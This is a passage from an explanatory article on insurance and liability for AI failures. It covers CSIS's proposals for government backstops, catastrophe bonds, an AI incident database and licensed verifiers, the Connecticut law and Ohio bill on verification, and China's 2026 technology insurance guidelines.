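The industry would then save nothing by preventing a $20.5 billion disaster from growing into a $30 billion one. The government could charge a premium for the top layer, but would find the right price as hard to set as insurers do. It could also set safety conditions itself, but AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which monitors America's reactors.

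The nuclear model also fits AI badly in practice. The Act covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites, which CSIS contrasts with millions of uses of AI in every part of the economy. A serious reactor accident happens at one site and would be hard to miss. If an agent wrongly reassured 200 people at 200 clinics, it might take months for anyone to connect the cases, and the insurers would then argue about whether they were one event.

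CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what kind of failure counts, how large the losses must be and who decides. It gives the example of the drug company Merck, which argued with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024.

Terrorism insurance offers a different model. After the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993, the British government helped insurers set up a mutual reinsurance pool, Pool Re, which kept central London insurable. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 served a similar purpose after the September 11 attacks. Under the Act, the government pays part of insurers' losses from an attack certified by the Treasury secretary. Insurers bear the rest, so they still have some reason to set their own conditions and prices.

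According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues warn that the American terrorism insurance programme works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. This should be a greater worry with AI, because a developer can reduce the risk by testing its model for longer before releasing it, while the owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists.

Officials could copy one part of the programme cheaply, without subsidising anyone. Each year, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the US Treasury invents a detailed attack and asks insurers to estimate what they would pay. Officials could similarly ask malpractice insurers what they would owe if a widely used model underestimated the seriousness of chest pain for six weeks. Many insurers probably couldn't answer, because they don't know which models their customers use, and being asked would give them a reason to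 find out.

Investors could take some of the extreme risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends. Buyers earn interest but lose some or all of their money if the named disaster happens. The bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but like a backstop, they need a clear definition of the disaster.

Some scholars think insurers will manage without a government backstop. According to CSIS, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a backstop could do harm even if it never paid out, because developers who expect the government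 to pay for a disaster may take more risk.

### An incident database and licensed verifiers

CSIS would prepare a layered backstop but delay it until better data exist. It would start with a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary mistakes voluntarily and anonymously, while a new law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The voluntary part is modeled on an aviation scheme NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them limited protection from punishment.

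The other remedies mainly determine who pays for a shared fault, but a database of incident reports could help stop the fault from doing more harm. If 50 clinics each see one strange case, each may blame bad luck. Fifty reports about the same model version would reveal a pattern, and the developer could withdraw that version before it harmed more patients. Regulators and insurers could also use the database to write better safety conditions.

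Trout and colleagues also want such a database, but doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations. They add that reports must be detailed enough to be useful without taking too long to write. To encourage honesty, CSIS would protect reports from use in lawsuits. Injured patients could lose evidence they need unless the underlying transcripts and test results remained available.

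CSIS also proposes convening state insurance officials to agree how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Finally, it proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that allows up to five such organisations from July 2027. The state will set the results AI systems must achieve, and the verifiers will write the technical tests. Developers and deployers can choose whether to take part, and courts will give a successful verification some weight as evidence.

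A bill in Ohio would go much further. If a verified system caused a type of harm the verifier had checked for, the court would presume the company was not liable. The patient could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lies to the verifier or concealed dangers. A patient whose heart attack the agent missed would usually lose, however careless the company had been. The company's insurer would have little to pay, so it would have little reason to demand a safer agent.

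The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, the same conflict of interest that the credit rating agencies had. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. This helps, but a verifier that fails too many customers may still lose business to a more lenient one. AI Frontiers prefer insurers for this reason, because an insurer that passes a dangerous system has to pay for the damage. CSIS expects insurers to use the verifiers' reports alongside their own checks. (The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the CSIS paper.)

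### China's use of insurance to promote AI

On 2 March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. CSIS reports that the guidelines name AI as a priority, alongside fields such as computer chips and quantum technology. They call for specialised policies and a national system of reserves to support them, starting in three regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The stated aim is to help new technology spread. US officials, by contrast, have mostly been approving insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage.

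Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the insurance industry overall. That growth came before the guidelines, so it is not evidence that they worked. Some insurers were already trying out AI policies at the time.

State backing can keep cover available when private insurers would withdraw. It can also weaken an insurer's judgement, because a state-controlled company that is supposed to promote AI will find it harder to refuse to cover a dangerous product. CSIS does not recommend the Chinese system for the United States and points out that Chinese insurers face far fewer lawsuits.

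The cover available in China is also narrower than the policy's goals. PICC, the country's largest property and casualty insurer, which is state-controlled, has begun to insure generative AI against claims over intellectual property, people's likenesses and damaged reputations. That cover apparently would not extend to a clinic whose AI agent missed a heart attack.
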